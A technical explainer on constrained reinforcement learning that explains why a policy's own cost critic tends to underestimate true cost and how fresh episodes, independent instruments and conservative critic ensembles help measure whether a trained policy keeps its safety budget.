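# Testing whether a trained policy keeps its constraints: independent measurement against the policy's own cost critic

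## Constraints, cost critics and three different readings of cost

Constrained reinforcement learning, or safe reinforcement learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error while keeping some measured harm below a limit. Typical applications are robots, self-driving cars and power grids. During training, the system needs a running estimate of the harm it will cause, which usually comes from a second learned program called the cost critic. After training, somebody has to decide whether the system respects the limit, and the critic's estimate is the most readily available figure. Relying on it is a problem because training repeatedly adjusted the system's behaviour to reduce that same estimate.

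Suppose a warehouse delivery robot earns reward for speed and incurs one unit of cost for each time step it spends in a hazard zone, such as a strip where forklifts turn. A delivery run lasts 1,000 time steps, and the operator allows an average of 25 units of cost per run. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, and tested learning algorithms on it with the same run length and cost limit. Each step with an unsafe interaction had a cost of 1, and every other step had a cost of 0. Averaged over the suite's eighteen constrained tasks, adding the constraint to a standard algorithm (PPO) removed about 97 per cent of the cost in excess of the limit, and the robots then earned 24 per cent of the reward they had earned without it.

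### The constraint

A policy, written π, is the rule that chooses the robot's next action from its current state (its position, speed and sensor readings). In practice the rule is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. An episode is one run from start to finish. At each step t, the environment returns two numbers, a reward r_t and a cost c_t.

A separate cost with a limit directly expresses a requirement such as "at most 25 units". The alternative is to subtract a penalty for hazards from the reward, which gives a single number, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to that limit. The robot drives through the hazard zones if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

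The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a cost function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a budget d. The discount factor shrinks later amounts, so that a unit of cost t steps from now counts as γ^t units. The expected cost of a policy is

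J_C(π) = E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …]

where E averages over starting positions and over everything random that happens along the way. J_R(π) is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The task is to find the policy with the highest J_R(π) among those that satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d. These are the feasible policies, as Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, define them.

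This guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it concerns an average. A robot that stays clear of the zones on nine runs and spends 200 steps in them on the tenth averages 20 units, so it is feasible. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that even the best policy under such a constraint can violate safety on individual runs. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object that the average also hides which starting states are dangerous, and they constrain the expected cost from each starting state separately. Other stricter constraints limit the probability of a very high-cost run, or the average cost over the worst runs. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero, which rules out any unsafe step because costs are never negative. The expected-cost constraint is still the standard one, and meeting it shows only that a policy is feasible.

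### One round of training

Actor-critic methods split the learning between several networks. The actor is the policy. The critics predict what will follow from an action: a reward critic for future reward, a cost critic for future cost. The quantity that the cost critic tries to predict is the cost value function,

Q_C(s, a) = the expected discounted cost from state s onward, if the robot takes action a now and follows π afterwards.

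Q_C is a fact about the policy and the warehouse. The critic, written Q̂_C, is a network's approximation to it.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and training adjusts it automatically. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) write the policy's objective as the average of Q_R − λ(Q_C − d), which the policy update is meant to increase. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ grows if the policy exceeds the budget, so cost weighs more heavily in the next update.

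Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the whole loop as pseudocode. Without the refinements that they add to it, and with the critics put before the policy, a round runs like this:

1. **Collect data.** The robot drives under the current policy. For every step the software stores the state, the action, the reward, the cost and the next state in a memory, the replay buffer.
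2. **Fit the critics.** The software draws a batch of stored steps. For each one it forms a target, c + γQ̂_C(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. It then moves the prediction Q̂_C(s, a) towards the target. The reward critic learns in a similar way.
3. **Update the policy.** The software changes the policy's weights so that it favours actions with a higher value of Q̂_R − λQ̂_C.
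4. **Update λ.** The new value is λ + α(average Q̂_C − d), or zero if that comes out negative. Here α is a small step size.

In the step 2 target, only the cost c comes from events on the warehouse floor. The rest is the critic's own prediction for the next state, so an error in that prediction spreads to the states that lead to it.

In step 4 the critic's absolute level matters, where for many other purposes only its ranking of actions would. Wu and colleagues stress this difference. A reward critic that is wrong everywhere by the same amount still picks out the better action, but the λ update compares the cost critic's output with a fixed threshold. Suppose that the budget is 25, the true cost is 31 and the critic predicts 22, all on one scale, with α at 0.01. The update lowers λ by 0.03, when the true figure would have raised it by 0.06. The next policy update then penalises hazard zones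 less, although the robot is already over budget. (An implementation can avoid this particular fault by driving λ with the recorded totals of the latest episodes. The critic still shapes the policy in step 3.)

Even with good estimates, the loop does not settle smoothly, because the policy and the multiplier keep adjusting to each other. *SGPC* (2026) describes severe oscillations in reward and cost, especially when the policy is close to the edge of the safe set. A policy trained to maximize reward tends to end up near that edge, since using the last few units of permitted cost usually allows some extra speed.

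### Prediction, training record, true cost

Suppose the robot has finished training. Its cost critic predicts 21 units per run, after conversion to the budget's scale. The logged training runs averaged 34. If the finished policy drove forever, it would average 28. Any of these numbers could be called "the policy's cost", but the policy is within budget only by the first.

The predicted cost comes from the same critic that guided the policy during training, so it takes no extra work to obtain. It tends to be too low because training moves the policy towards whatever behaviour the critic predicts will have a low cost.

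The training record consists of costs the robot actually incurred, so no critic can distort it. But it covers all the policies used during training, most of which no longer exist. Ray and colleagues recommend recording it as a cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. The robot's permitted rate is 25/1,000, or 0.025 per step. The rate is meant to measure how much harm was done during training, and they report the final policy's cost separately. They concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one. The training average can therefore be within budget even if the final policy came from a point when the cost was high.

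How far the training record can differ from the finished policy's behavior depends on the kind of algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced, so training cost and test cost coincide at any given moment. Off-policy algorithms reuse old data and often collect new data with a variant of the policy that explores more, in which case the two costs differ. Li and colleagues measured both on simulated driving tasks. At an intersection without traffic lights, a version of a method called ORAC had 3,589 collisions and road departures during data collection, against 739 for a method called CAL. In 2,000 test runs, the finished policies had 19 and 24 such events, respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce. Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so the results are weak evidence of which method is better, but the nearly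 fivefold gap during training was not visible in the finished policies' test results.

The true expected cost is J_C(π) for the specific policy about to be deployed, in the environment where it will run. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) include the environment in their notation by requiring the constraint to hold under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know. A cost computed under a learned model describes only that model. In their hardware experiment, a remote-controlled race car that kept only the average prediction of several critics within budget incurred higher costs during training than one that had to satisfy the whole group of critics.

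Nobody can observe J_C(π) directly, because it is an average over infinitely many possible runs. One can estimate it by running the finished policy on fresh episodes and averaging the recorded cost, with a confidence bound to account for sampling error. Wu and colleagues separately report the gap between the critic's estimate and an average over 100 test episodes, the cost of the training episodes, and the cost in extra evaluation episodes.

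### Putting the numbers on one scale

The critic's prediction and the operator's budget usually come in different units. Critics predict discounted cost, and Wu and colleagues use γ = 0.99, a common choice. The robot's budget of 25 is a plain count over 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues likewise state their constraints for the undiscounted total of an episode. With γ = 0.99, the same 25 hazard steps give very different discounted totals, depending on when they occur:

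| When the 25 hazard steps occur | Undiscounted total | Discounted total from the start of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| Spread evenly over the run | 25 | about 2.5 |
| In the last 25 steps | 25 | about 0.001 |

The middle row gives the usual rule of thumb, which is to divide the permitted cost per step by 1 − γ, here 0.025/0.01 = 2.5. If the robot's hazard steps are evenly spread, a critic prediction of 3 corresponds to 30 units per run, which exceeds the budget of 25, even though 3 looks very safe beside 25. The rule fails when costs bunch together, for instance because the hazard zones lie near the delivery point and the robot reaches them late.

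The starting point also matters because J_C(π) measures cost from the beginning of an episode, whereas the λ update in the loop averages the critic over states drawn from the replay buffer, many of them from the middle of a run. If the robot always starts in a quiet corner, the two averages differ even when the critic is perfect.

The cleanest remedy is to compute both totals from the same test episodes, using the discounted total to check the critic and the undiscounted total to check the budget. Gao and colleagues do the first of these checks, comparing critics with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes. Whether costs are discounted can affect which methods appear to work. *SaFormer* (2023), which trains policies from logged data, reports that every method it used for comparison broke the constraint in the undiscounted setting. That setting also used different budgets, so discounting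 may not fully explain the result.

### New episodes and new instruments

There are two ways for a test to be independent of training, and they guard against different faults.

Held-out data are episodes, records or prompts that played no part in training or selecting the policy. For the robot, this could mean a thousand runs with the shelves and hazard zones in new positions. Safety Gym rearranges its layouts randomly for every episode. Ray and colleagues did not set any layouts aside for testing, but they note that their tool makes such a split easy. Held-out runs show whether a policy has only memorised its training layouts. They also bypass the critic, because the test counts costs as they occur instead of predicting them.

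However, fresh runs still count cost the same way the training runs did. Suppose the warehouse software detects hazard zones by looking up the robot's position on a stored floor map, and the map omits one hazardous strip beside the loading bay. Cutting across that strip is fast and incurs no recorded cost, so the policy will learn to do it. A thousand fresh runs will then record no cost there, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Catching the fault requires an independent instrument, meaning a way of scoring cost that the policy was not trained against, such as an overhead camera that played no part in training.

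Safety Gym contains a harmless case of the same thing. The easier version of its "Goal" task includes a fragile vase, and by design hitting it adds no cost. A policy that smashed the vase on every run could still score zero cost on any number of new layouts. Ray and colleagues discuss the general worry that a badly designed cost function yields an unsafe system that satisfies its constraint. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements instead of writing them by hand. That helps with omissions like the missing strip, but the cost function used for measurement is then a trained model with errors of its own.

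This problem does not come up in most simulator experiments, because the cost function defines harm and so cannot mismeasure it. Fresh episodes are then enough to check a critic. When a learned model does the scoring, a policy can appear low-cost on new data for the same reason it did in training.

A policy is feasible if, once training is finished, its expected cost, correctly scored, is at most d. This definition doesn't specify what evidence is good enough to show that. The critic's prediction takes no extra work to obtain, and the training log takes almost none. Fresh runs take up robot time and may do damage, and a second instrument has to be found or built. Whether the extra measurement is worthwhile depends on how far wrong the readily available readings can be, and in which direction.

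## Theory: why a cost estimate used in training reads too low

Training shifts the policy towards behaviour with low estimated costs. Some of that behaviour really does have a low cost, and some only appears to because the cost critic's error is negative. The estimates for the chosen behaviour therefore tend to be too low, even if the critic's errors averaged zero beforehand.

### The minimum of noisy estimates

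Suppose the robot can choose among several actions at a crossing. Action a has true cost Q(a), and the critic's estimate is Q̂(a) = Q(a) + ε_a, where the noise ε_a averages zero. The smallest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for any particular action:

min_b Q̂(b) ≤ Q̂(a), for every action a.

Now average both sides over the noise. The right-hand side becomes Q(a), and since the inequality holds for every a, it holds for the truly cheapest action too:

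E[min_b Q̂(b)] ≤ min_b Q(b).

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) argue in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates come out too high because the learner takes a maximum over them. Wu and colleagues make the corresponding argument for cost, where the estimates come out too low.

The effect can be large. If the robot has ten actions, each with a true cost of 20, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 5, the smallest estimate averages about 12.3, nearly eight units below the true cost. With two actions the average is 17.2, and with a hundred it is 7.5. The shape of the noise matters much less than the number of actions. Thrun and Schwartz assumed uniform noise between −ε and ε, and found that the bias for n equally good actions is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), before discounting. For ten actions, uniform noise with the same standard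 deviation of 5 gives an average minimum of 12.9.

The bias is largest when all actions have the same true cost. If one action's true cost is so far below the others that noise never changes which estimate is lowest, the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and a small one in games, where few moves are good. A warehouse robot's task is closer to fine-grained navigation, so its cost estimate is prone to a large bias.

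Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, a manager estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that project will be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased, because the manager chose it for its high estimate. Smith and Winkler compared the estimate with the true value of the chosen option, which is the comparison that matters for a policy about to be deployed. Noise in the estimates can lead to choosing an option whose true cost is not the lowest, so this gap is at least as large as the one in the inequality. Developers of language models face a related problem when they train against a learned reward model.

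They worked out the gap for three options with evenly spaced true values. The published figures came from a faulty simulation and were too small, so the table uses Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), turned round for cost and scaled to noise of 5 units:

| Spacing between true costs | Average shortfall of the chosen option's reading | Chance of choosing the cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.25 | 33% |
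| 5 | 2.70 | 73% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 92% |
| 15 | 0.35 | 98% |

A cost estimate can be too low even when it usually leads to the right choice. At a spacing of 5, the choice is right nearly three times in four, but the estimate is still 2.7 units too low on average.

### Small policy updates in place of a minimum

The proof relies on an explicit minimum over actions, which the training loop described earlier does not take. Thrun and Schwartz analysed Q-learning, where the target uses the best estimate over all next actions. The actor-critic target instead uses the estimate for the action the current policy would take. Any minimising happens in the policy update, which shifts the policy slightly towards actions with low cost estimates.

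Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed for reward that small shifts can be enough, and Gao and colleagues carried the argument over to cost. It compares two updates of the same policy. One follows the critic and yields π_est. The other follows the true cost, which nobody knows in practice, and yields π_true. Writing Q̂ and Q for the estimated and true cost of each policy's actions, averaged over states, the argument is a chain:

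Q̂(π_est) ≤ Q̂(π_true) ≤ Q(π_true) ≤ Q(π_est).

The left-hand inequality holds for small enough steps because the update that produced π_est lowers the critic's estimate fastest. The right-hand inequality holds because the update that produced π_true lowers the true cost fastest. Together, the three inequalities give Q̂(π_est) ≤ Q(π_est), so the critic underestimates the true cost of π_est.

But the middle inequality assumes that the critic is initially exact or too low for π_true. If the critic starts out too high, the inequality fails and the critic may still read too high for the updated policy. Without the assumption, we can conclude only that the critic's error for π_est is at most its error for π_true. So following the critic pushes the error down relative to following the true cost, but doesn't guarantee that the error ends below zero. That has to be checked by measurement, and Wu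 and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found low readings in the algorithms they checked (SAC-Lag, CPO and PID Lagrangian).

The chain also describes a policy that is only minimising cost. Gao and colleagues apply it to periods when the policy is breaking its constraint. In the ordinary loop the policy favours actions with a high Q̂_R − λQ̂_C, so it may choose an action because its reward is overestimated or because its cost is underestimated. If the ten equal actions from before also have equal rewards, and both critics have independent noise of 5, the chosen action's cost estimate averages 14.6 with λ = 1 and 19.2 with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0 it averages 20, the true value, because cost plays no part in the choice. Wu and colleagues accordingly state their inequality for a multiplier above zero.

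Evaluating a fixed policy means averaging over its next actions instead of taking a minimum, so if the errors in the cost estimates have mean zero, their average does too. Suppose an engineer freezes the robot's policy, collects fresh runs and fits a new critic to them. The new critic may be wrong for other reasons, such as a network too small to represent the cost, but selection does not bias its estimates downwards. The runs need to be fresh because the records in the old replay buffer that happened to make a dangerous shortcut look low-cost are the same ones that drew the policy towards it. A critic refitted to those records would also underestimate the shortcut's cost.

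### Passing the budget by luck

The problem remains when the multiplier λ falls to zero. λ reaches zero because the critic's cost estimates are within budget, and training then optimises the policy for reward among behaviours that the critic estimates to be within budget. This still selects for behaviours whose cost the critic underestimates, even though the policy is no longer trained to minimise cost.

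Suppose twenty candidate policies all cut through the forklift strip. Each has a true cost of 28 against a budget of 25, and the estimates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A candidate appears to pass if its error is −3 or lower, which happens 27 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of the twenty appears to pass 99.8 per cent of the time. Suppose the pool also includes slower policies that are within budget. Cutting through the strip makes a policy faster and so earns it more reward, so the best-rewarded policy among those that appear to pass will almost always be infeasible.

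Among policies with a true cost of 28 that pass, the average estimate is 21.9. That is about six units too low but well within the budget, so the selected policy's estimate will not look suspicious.

The figure of 99.8 per cent assumes that the twenty policies have independent errors. Policies from one training run share a critic and most of their data, so their errors tend to be similar. If all twenty shared a single error, they would pass or fail together, and the chance that any passes would drop to 27 per cent. Real cases fall between these extremes. The chance also depends on the size of the violation. A policy with a true cost of 35 passes only 2.3 per cent of the time, and even twenty independent ones produce a pass in just 37 per cent of cases. Selection by threshold therefore mostly lets through policies that are moderately over budget. Training also tends to produce such policies,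 because optimising for reward leaves a policy near the limit. A developer who picks a checkpoint from a run by its reward and estimated cost is selecting in this way.

### How small errors build up

Much of the noise we have taken as given so far comes from bootstrapping, which means training a critic towards targets that contain its own predictions. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes the result for reward critics as systematic overestimation that can persist throughout training.

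Fujimoto and colleagues derive the build-up. No fit is perfect, so each prediction misses its target by some amount e:

Q̂_C(s, a) = c + γE[Q̂_C(s′, a′)] + e.

If we substitute the same equation for Q̂_C(s′, a′), then for the state after that, and so on to the end of the run, the critic's prediction becomes the expected discounted sum of c + e over all future steps. The true value is the expected discounted sum of c alone, so the critic's total error is the expected discounted sum of the misses, e.

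If each update misses by −0.1, the total error approaches −0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = −0.1/(1 − γ), which is −10 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the critic starts out correct, its error is about −1 after ten rounds of updating every state and −6.3 after a hundred. At a discount factor of 0.9, the error would never go below −1, but the critic would give almost no weight to a hazard fifty steps ahead.

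For the warehouse robot, much smaller errors would be enough to make an infeasible policy appear feasible. The robot's budget is about 2.5 on the discounted scale, and a policy that spends 28 steps in the zones has a total of about 2.8. A constant error of −0.005 per step, one two-hundredth of a hazard step, lowers the estimate from about 2.8 to 2.3, which is within budget. An engineer inspecting the critic's fit at individual steps would hardly notice an error of that size.

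Errors that were positive at some steps and negative at others would largely cancel in the sum, but the policy's choice of actions disrupts this. The policy avoids actions whose cost is overestimated, so those errors rarely enter the targets of other states. It takes actions whose cost is underestimated, which passes those errors back to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues make this point about reward, and Gao and colleagues make it about cost.

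Thrun and Schwartz saw an extreme case in an early experiment with a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle to a goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, so no true value could exceed 1, but one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more. Their best-performing method failed completely once the discount factor reached 0.98, which is below the 0.99 that Wu and colleagues use. Modern networks and training methods work with such discount factors, so the exact figure no longer applies, but the arithmetic behind it still holds.

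### The multiplier's response to a low reading

Unlike the reward critic, the cost critic has to be accurate in absolute terms, because the λ update compares its estimate with the budget. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the exact version of the optimisation problem, where the best λ is infinite when the estimated cost is above the budget and zero otherwise. With a budget of 25, an estimate of 24.9 instead of 25.1 changes the best λ from infinite to zero. Practical algorithms move λ in small steps, so the change is more gradual but still in the same direction.

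Those small steps have an awkward consequence. When the critic drives the update, λ stops changing only when the average reading equals the budget. Suppose the critic always reads 6 units low. While the true cost is 28, the reading is 22, so λ falls and the policy spends more time in the hazard zones. λ keeps falling until the reading reaches 25, at which point the true cost is 31. (This assumes that training settles at all and that the constraint is what holds the policy back.)

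At the end of such a run, the critic's estimate is 25, which matches the budget. An unbiased critic would also estimate 25, but the true cost would then be 25. Because the training loop adjusts the policy until the estimate matches the budget, a match doesn't show whether the constraint holds.

Updating λ from recorded episode costs prevents the critic's error from directly affecting λ. A critic that is 6 units low everywhere then does no harm, because a uniform shift doesn't change the estimated cost differences between actions. An error that varies by location can still do harm. If the critic underestimates the cost of the forklift strip and is accurate elsewhere, the policy update will favour the strip, and raising λ can only increase the penalty on cost everywhere.

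### Taking the smaller of two critics

Many later algorithms adopted Fujimoto and colleagues' fix for inflated reward estimates. Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller prediction in the target. That prediction may be too low, as *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also stresses, but underestimating reward is the more cautious error. The policy avoids actions that look poor, so such errors tend not to spread.

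Using the same line of code for the cost critic has the opposite effect. If the true cost is 28 and two independent critics each have noise of 5, the smaller estimate averages 25.2 and the larger averages 30.8. Taking the minimum therefore removes most of the apparent violation before the policy has selected anything. The cautious choice is the larger estimate, or something like the method of Wu and colleagues, who train several cost critics and add a multiple of their standard deviation to their mean.

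That formula corrects errors only where the critics disagree. Wu and colleagues train all their critics on the same data, with different starting weights. If the data contain no collisions from the forklift strip, every critic can predict a low cost there, and the standard deviation will then be small.

Another way to use two critics, which comes closer to removing the bias, is to choose the action with one and estimate its cost with the other. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced this double estimator for reward and found that it sometimes errs in the opposite direction. In the example with ten actions, the critic used to choose the action gives it an estimate of about 12.3, while a second critic with independent errors gives the correct value of 20 on average. Fujimoto and colleagues tried the idea in actor-critic training and found that it reduced the bias without eliminating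 it. Their critics' errors were not independent, because both critics learned from the same replay buffer and each one's targets used the other's predictions.

### Sample average approximation

Operations researchers face a similar problem when they plan under uncertainty. Someone positioning a fleet of lorries wants the plan with the lowest expected cost but cannot average over every possible day of orders. Sample average approximation replaces the expectation with an average over n sampled days and finds the plan that has the lowest average cost on those days.

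The winning plan's average cost on the sampled days underestimates the best achievable cost. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) prove this in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, using the inequality from the start of this section with plans in place of actions. They explain that the optimiser has "inside information" about which days will occur. They also prove that, on average, the bias never grows as n increases. Averaging a hundred independent estimates for each of the ten robot actions would shrink the noise from 5 to 0.5 and raise the expected minimum from 12.3 to 19.2. A critic's error shrinks less dependably with more data, because part of it comes from the network and from bootstrapping.

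Once a plan is fixed, its average cost on a new, independent sample is an unbiased estimate of its true expected cost, regardless of how the planner found it.

Keeping the original sample and adding a safety margin is harder than drawing a fresh sample, as Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) explain in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Nobody knows beforehand which plan the optimiser will choose, so the margin has to hold simultaneously for every plan it could choose. The size of the margin depends on how rich that set of plans is, and the standard bounds can be much looser than necessary. For a neural-network policy, the set covers every setting of the weights. With a fresh sample, the margin only has to cover the policy being tested.

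In those results the sampled cost is the objective, whereas in constrained reinforcement learning it is part of the constraint. Sample average approximation also has a version for constraints. *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) notes work on constraints on expected values, and quotes a warning that sample sizes calculated in advance to ensure feasibility are typically quite conservative. With smaller samples, the optimiser can find plans that satisfy the constraint on the sampled cases but violate it on others, which is the threshold problem again.

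In *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. Their constraints require a solution to work in at least a given share of random scenarios. One of their tasks is to pack the most profitable items without exceeding uncertain capacity limits. On the largest packing problems, with 100 items and ten limits, they used sample average approximation with 1,000 scenarios, then checked its solutions on a million others. A quarter of the solutions were feasible when the required share was 90 per cent, and none were when it was 99 per cent. On a harder set of packing problems with irregular noise, 65 per cent still failed with 10,000 scenarios. Some of the failed solutions had a higher profit than any feasible solution the tested methods found, just as the fast robot policies did.

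Their own method, ACCESS, separates the search from the feasibility check. It generates 1,000 candidate solutions, then scores all of them on a million scenarios that the search never used and returns the most profitable one that passes. Even this final choice can favour a lucky candidate, and a few of the returned solutions did fall short. A stricter variant therefore raises the pass mark by

√(ln(N/δ) / 2m),

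where N is the number of candidates, m the number of fresh scenarios and δ the accepted chance of error. With N = 1,000, m = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the increase is 0.0022, or about a fifth of a percentage point. For a single candidate it would be 0.0012, so considering a thousand does not even double it. The stricter variant was feasible on every instance, and on average it gave up at most 0.64 per cent of the best known profit or other objective in any setting.

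*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adds a qualification from a related problem: estimating how good the winning option in a randomised experiment really is. It compared several corrections in simulations and found that the best method depended on how much the options differed. The uncorrected estimate did best when they differed greatly. For similar options, the best method was cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another. Policies from late in a training run usually resemble one another, so they are closer to the case in which separate data help.

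Dumouchelle and colleagues could get separate data quickly because their graphics processor could score 1,000 candidates on a million scenarios in seconds. But a robot that takes ten minutes per delivery run would need nineteen years to drive a million runs.

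## Simulator experiments: the critic's estimate against measured cost

In a simulator, thousands of delivery runs require only computing time. Researchers can stop training at any point, run the current policy for hundreds of episodes, and compare the cost of those episodes with the critic's prediction. Two groups did this for standard algorithms, and both found that the cost critic was optimistic, meaning it predicted less than the true cost. Both then proposed repairs, as did others before and after them.

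### Measuring the gap

The researchers freeze the policy at some point in training, run it for many episodes and average the discounted cost. They subtract that average from the critic's estimate. A negative result means the critic's estimate was too low.

Wu and colleagues measured the gap for SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm. Each measurement averaged 100 episodes. On both example tasks they found what they call severe underestimation, and the policy also kept to its constraint poorly. They plot the gap over training but give no number for its size.

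Gao and colleagues tested two other algorithms. They trained each method six times from different random starting points and used 1,000 episodes per measurement. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) looks for the best policy close to the current one that should still meet the constraint. PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with a controller that responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and how fast the cost is rising. Both critics underestimated the cost throughout training in the environments tested, though here too the paper shows the size of the gap only as curves. CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. PID Lagrangian exceeded it on two tasks where a simulated body must run without breaking a speed limit.

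Wu and colleagues attribute much of the underestimation to off-policy learning, and reusing old data may widen the gap between estimated and measured cost. But CPO and PID Lagrangian are on-policy algorithms, and their critics also underestimated cost, so the gap can appear without reused data.

The number of episodes determines how small a gap the comparison can detect. If the warehouse robot's discounted cost averages 2.8 per episode with a standard deviation of 3, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.3, as large as the difference between 2.8 and the robot's discounted budget of 2.5. Over 1,000 episodes, the standard error falls to about 0.1. A severe gap shows up with either number of episodes, but 100 could easily miss one just large enough to hide a violation.

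Neither experiment shows why the critic underestimated cost. Selecting for low estimates would lead to underestimates, but the critic would also predict too little for a while if the policy became more dangerous faster than the critic could learn. Fitting a new critic to fresh runs of the frozen policy would help separate these explanations, but neither paper reports doing so. The curves also give only one value at each point in training, so they don't show whether the critic was equally wrong everywhere or mainly wrong about particular hazards.

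### Several critics and a margin

Wu and colleagues' repair, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), has two parts. The first is the ensemble of cost critics, whose combined estimate is

Q̂_UCB = mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation.

The critics should agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are thin. Disagreement raises the cost estimate, which steers the policy away from regions with little data.

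Suppose six critics estimate the cost of a route at 20, 21, 22, 24, 25 and 26 units, when its true cost is 28 and the budget is 25. The mean is 23 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. The combined estimate is the mean plus k standard deviations. With k = 0.5 it is 24.1, so the route appears to be within budget. With k = 2 it is 27.3, which is over budget. Wu and colleagues used k = 2 in their first demonstration, where the combined estimate exceeded the measured cost, and k = 0.5 in the final method on all tasks but one.

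The researchers call the result an upper confidence bound, but they don't state how likely it is to lie above the true cost. If the true cost were normally distributed with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, the bound with k = 0.5 would lie above it about 69 per cent of the time. The training procedure doesn't guarantee that distribution, and the researchers choose k for good performance.

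A large margin has a price, since it also rules out policies that are within budget. The second part of CAL is meant to let the margin shrink. In the policy update, it replaces λ with

λ̃ = max(0, λ − b(d − Q̂_UCB)),

where b is a positive constant. Take λ = 0.5, b = 10 and a discounted budget of 2.5. If the combined estimate is 2.6, λ̃ jumps to 1.5, and the policy update penalises cost three times as heavily at once, without waiting for λ to climb. If the estimate is 2.47, λ̃ drops to 0.2. This technique, the augmented Lagrangian method, damps the swings between too much caution and too little. The policy then stays in one region for longer and collects more data there. As the critics come to agree, their standard deviation falls and the margin falls with it.

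Wu and colleagues compared CAL with other methods over six training runs per task, using Safety Gym and a set of running tasks with speed limits. With k = 0, which removes the margin, violations rose markedly, and on two button-pressing tasks the policy never settled within its limit. With b = 0, reward and cost fluctuated severely. CAL also had fewer violations during training than a version that used a much larger k without the augmented Lagrangian. CAL updates its networks 20 times per simulator step on most tasks, more often than the other methods do by default, which could make the comparison unfair. Wu and colleagues therefore reran the off-policy competitors with more updates on two tasks. The competitors earned higher rewards but did not satisfy their constraints any better.

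The k = 0 result is better evidence that low estimates cause violations than the gap curves are, because in the k = 0 experiment the researchers changed the estimate and the violations changed too.

However, on PointButton2, a button-pressing task, the combined estimate was not above the measured cost early in training. Wu and colleagues explain that the critics have trouble learning costs in this task because they are sparse. This exception is serious because a policy most needs a margin when it has little experience of the hazards. Since the critics all learn from the same stored runs, their estimates can be both similar and too low, and even a large k then adds almost nothing.

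### A trial with real advertisers

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL outside a simulator, on a commercial platform that bids for advertising slots on behalf of advertisers. The policy scales each bid by a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. Its reward is the amount advertisers pay, and the constraint is that each advertiser should reach a target return on investment. The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. The platform kept each policy fixed for a week before updating it, and advertisers switched between the competing methods so that differences among advertisers would not favour any one method.

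Even with its conservative critic, CAL's policy violated the return targets at rates of 18.15 and 17.26 per cent in the third and fourth weeks. The four other methods violated them more often, at rates between 19.50 and 23.12 per cent, and CAL brought in more than twice as much in payments as the best of them.

The violation rates measure what fixed policies did in a real market, so they don't depend on the critic. But Wu and colleagues do not report the critic's predictions, so we can't tell whether the remaining violations came from low predictions, changes in the market between weekly updates, or targets that no bidding policy could have met.

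### Extra cost near remembered hazards

Gao and colleagues keep a single critic and raise the costs it learns from. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost to states that resemble ones where the policy recently incurred real cost:

1. **Remember.** The software stores every state with a positive cost from the latest batch of episodes, in compressed form.
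2. **Compare.** For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and scores each by similarity, as 0.001/(l² + 0.001), where l is the distance between the two compressed states.
3. **Add.** It sums the ten scores and takes the square root. After rescaling, this is the added cost c_I, and the critic's target becomes c + βc_I + γQ̂_C(s′, a′), where β sets the strength.
4. **Correct.** It compares the critic's estimate with the true value and raises β if the estimate is too low, or lowers it if the estimate is too high.

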